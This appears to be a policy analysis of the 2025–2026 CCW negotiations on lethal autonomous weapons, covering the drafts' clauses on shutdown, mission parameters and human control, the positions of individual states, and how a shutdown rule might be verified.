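The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. In 2023, they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could therefore lead to a treaty, a political declaration or no agreement at all. Both the group and the member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block any text.

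### The December 2025 draft

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible wording in a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it describes as able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Several clauses deal with weapons that behave in ways their users did not intend.

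The strictest clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Those circumstances include an enemy who tries to deceive the weapon. A drone that reliably tells tanks from buses in peacetime tests could therefore be unlawful to use if the commander has reason to expect decoys or false satellite signals. The clause does not specify how accurately a commander must be able to predict the effects.

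The other clauses use "should" instead of "prohibited". Under one, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The draft gives no figures, so a commander who lets a weapon search 500 square kilometres for a week has still limited its area and duration. Under a related clause, states should set a defined perimeter and restrict attacks to military objects.

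Another clause asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission. Some observers objected to the word "significantly", as Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports. Their concern is reasonable because small changes add up. If software enlarges a search area of 5 square kilometres by 10 percent ten times, the area grows to 13 square kilometres:

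5 × 1.1¹⁰ = 13

The clause also covers only changes that the weapon makes by itself. If an intruder breaks into the software and enlarges the area, that counts as human intervention on a literal reading. An enemy who falsifies the weapon's satellite position doesn't need to change any parameter.

The shutdown clause asks states to ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner", that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. The CCW's 1996 landmine protocol defines these mechanisms. A self-destructing mine blows itself up, a self-neutralising mine makes itself inoperable, and a self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential part, such as its battery, runs out.

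The words "and/or" allow a state to choose between a stop command and an automatic mechanism. A drone with only a stop command would comply, although jamming can block the command. So would a drone with only a 30-minute self-destruct timer, although nobody could stop it from attacking a bus in the third minute. The draft leaves open what "timely" means and what should trigger an automatic mechanism.

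The draft does not mention hacking, spoofing, jamming or poisoned data. It calls for tests with realistic simulations, which could, but need not, include an enemy's countermeasures. It also calls for measures against "unintended bias" in data sets, which would not cover false data planted deliberately by an enemy. The expert group was more explicit in 2019, when it included among its eleven guiding principles that states should consider cybersecurity against hacking and data spoofing when they develop or buy such weapons. Under its 2023 mandate, the group was to build on its earlier conclusions, so states did not necessarily reject that principle by leaving it out of the draft. Still, the draft is weaker on this point than US Directive 3000.09, which requires tests against an adversary's countermeasures.

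### What survived in the September 2026 report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Presenting the report the following week, in den Bosch said it contained a characterisation of autonomous weapons, prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

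*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Despite this objection, the adopted text keeps both human judgement and control. According to Italy, people can exercise them directly or indirectly, which could include a commander who sets limits before launch and has no contact with the weapon afterwards.

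The chair deleted a clause against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

The clause limiting changes to mission parameters probably disappeared on the last evening. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised, according to another United Nations transcript. The clause was apparently still in the text at that point. A week later, France listed it among the missing elements. The omission also matters for the other limits, because a restriction on area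 or duration means little if the weapon can relax it.

France also listed legal reviews of modified systems, technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. The United States agreed that the group had not settled when and how states should review modifications. A software update can change what a weapon attacks, so without a rule on reviewing modifications, a state could review a weapon once and then alter its behaviour without another review.

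Delegates' statements are less clear about whether the shutdown clause survived. France did not name it as missing, which suggests that it survived in some form, but France also did not name the manufacturing clause, which had certainly been removed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report, according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Needed", depending on context | Kept, exercised directly or indirectly |
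| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Prohibited | Opposed by the United States; outcome unclear |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and attacks | Recommended | Not on France's list of missing elements |
| Significant changes to mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Missing |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | Recommended | Not on France's list of missing elements |
| Review of modified systems | Recommended | Missing |
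| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Hacking, spoofing and data manipulation | Not mentioned | Not in the chair's summary |

Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it enough of a basis for treaty negotiations.

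### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Russia told the other member states in September that the law of war fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It argued that such weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In the final week of talks, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia also objected to a clause on predictability, traceability and explainability because nobody had defined these terms. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, and Russia offered to work on definitions, but definitions alone would not remove its objection to new restrictions.

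The American objections were more technical. The United States opposed the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, because it considered the wording unclear and thought existing prohibitions already covered the matter. States are party to different treaties, so a slightly inaccurate restatement of the law could appear to bind a country to a rule it never accepted. In September, the US delegation praised the report's paragraphs on control and judgement, and asked for several more years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

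Pakistan gave the most precise answer to both countries. A commander can judge a weapon's likely effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and can rely on that judgement only if the weapon behaves consistently. After an unlawful attack, investigators can establish who was responsible only if they can trace and explain what the system did. Existing law requires both the judgement and the investigation, but it does not require a machine-learning system to make either possible.

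Specific shutdown duties would have a precedent in the law of war. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. It also requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Governments at the time evidently thought general principles were not enough for a weapon nobody could recall.

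China's brief September statement welcomed the report and called for a new mandate that all sides could accept. China gave more of its reasoning in a 2022 working paper, which proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, any weapon that can be shut down would be allowed. China could therefore support a shutdown requirement and still develop most autonomous weapons.

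Austria wants a treaty because it fears that many national interpretations will undermine the law. It said another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the issues left open in the final week.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep every element of the draft and to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others to objects that are military by nature. Under this rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank but not a farm truck that fighters have borrowed, even though the law may allow an attack on the truck. Software can recognise a tank by its shape, but a truck's status depends on who is using it. The rule would therefore stop autonomous weapons from attacking many of the targets they are most likely to misjudge, but it would not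 protect a civilian vehicle that the software mistakes for a tank. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), posted on the organisation's law blog on 3 December, repeated the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems.

Like the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, supports a treaty and a ban on systems that target people. It argues that users must understand how a weapon works and limit what it does, and that software may reproduce racism, sexism and other discrimination. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked for wording that would make the draft's recommended safeguards mandatory.

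### Two more years of talks

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Sixty-six of them belonged to the CCW and made up just over half of its members. The CCW decides by consensus, so they could not start negotiations there by themselves.

The member states met from 16 to 21 November for the Review Conference, held about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding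 framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group is now to work out an instrument, not just its elements. But the same countries can block the result in 2028, and they have not promised to accept any limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

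### Decision support and intelligence summaries

Software that proposes targets or writes intelligence reports falls outside the December draft as long as a person makes the final choice. The draft would not have applied to the false report about the Chinese ship, or to the target database that listed the school in Minab as a military site. It asks states to reduce automation bias only among people who use autonomous weapons, though staff who approve a computer's target list all day probably face that risk more often.

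The September report may have blurred this boundary. It describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could include an analysis program just because it can supply data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review that program as part of the weapon. Sari doubts that states intended such a broad result, and In den Bosch said the change made no real difference. Even on the broad reading, the description would not cover a summary that only people read.

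Some weapons may also fall outside the characterisation. The chair explained that "a specific group of targets" in the report means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category of objects from which the weapon chooses. The characterisation, and any shutdown duty attached to it, might therefore not cover a drone swarm sent against one identified column of tanks. The chair's explanation does not settle Just Security's case of tanks that scatter before the swarm arrives.

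Other initiatives cover more kinds of software but are not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration applies to military AI in general, including decision support, and calls for testing, training to reduce automation bias, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

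The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have a similarly broad scope. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The declarations give willing governments a common list of good practices, but they do not fill the gap left by the CCW, because the countries with the most advanced military AI can ignore them without breaking any promise.

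### How could anyone verify a shutdown requirement?

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a tank's gun, but a drone with a working stop function looks the same as one without it. The simplest test is a demonstration in which the owner launches the weapon, sends the stop command and measures how long the weapon takes to obey. One success proves little. If a weapon ignored 5 percent of stop commands, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of obeying 60 in a row:

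0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

Sixty successful tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. These figures apply only to the tested conditions, which may not include jamming.

The weapon that inspectors test may also run different software from the weapons at the front. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file, could help detect this. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Inspectors could compare the hash of the tested software with the hashes on randomly chosen drones without seeing the program. They would have to read the memory chips directly, since altered software could report the expected hash. The owner could also install a different version the day after the inspection.

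An automatic mechanism is easier to check if it is separate from the recognition software. Inspectors could examine a mechanical timer, or a battery that must run out within a certain time, without learning how the weapon finds its targets. The CCW's landmine protocol shows how precise such a rule can be. At most 10 percent of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in no more than 1 percent of cases:

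0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

A rule for drones could set similar failure rates over minutes instead of days. States would probably resist publishing the time limits, because an enemy who knows when a drone must shut down can hide until then.

Countries can also examine captured drones for a timer or stop function. This requires no cooperation from the owner, but the evidence comes from an opponent with an interest in finding a violation. A working self-destruct mechanism may also leave little to examine.

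Governments have shown little interest in inspections. Before the September report was adopted, Turkey stated that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Russia opposed even a paragraph telling states to investigate incidents with their own weapons, because it considered this interference in internal affairs. The United States supports voluntary exchanges of information. The landmine protocol relies on national reports and consultations rather than routine inspections. If a shutdown rule for autonomous weapons followed that model, each government would test its own weapons and decide what to tell the others about the failures.
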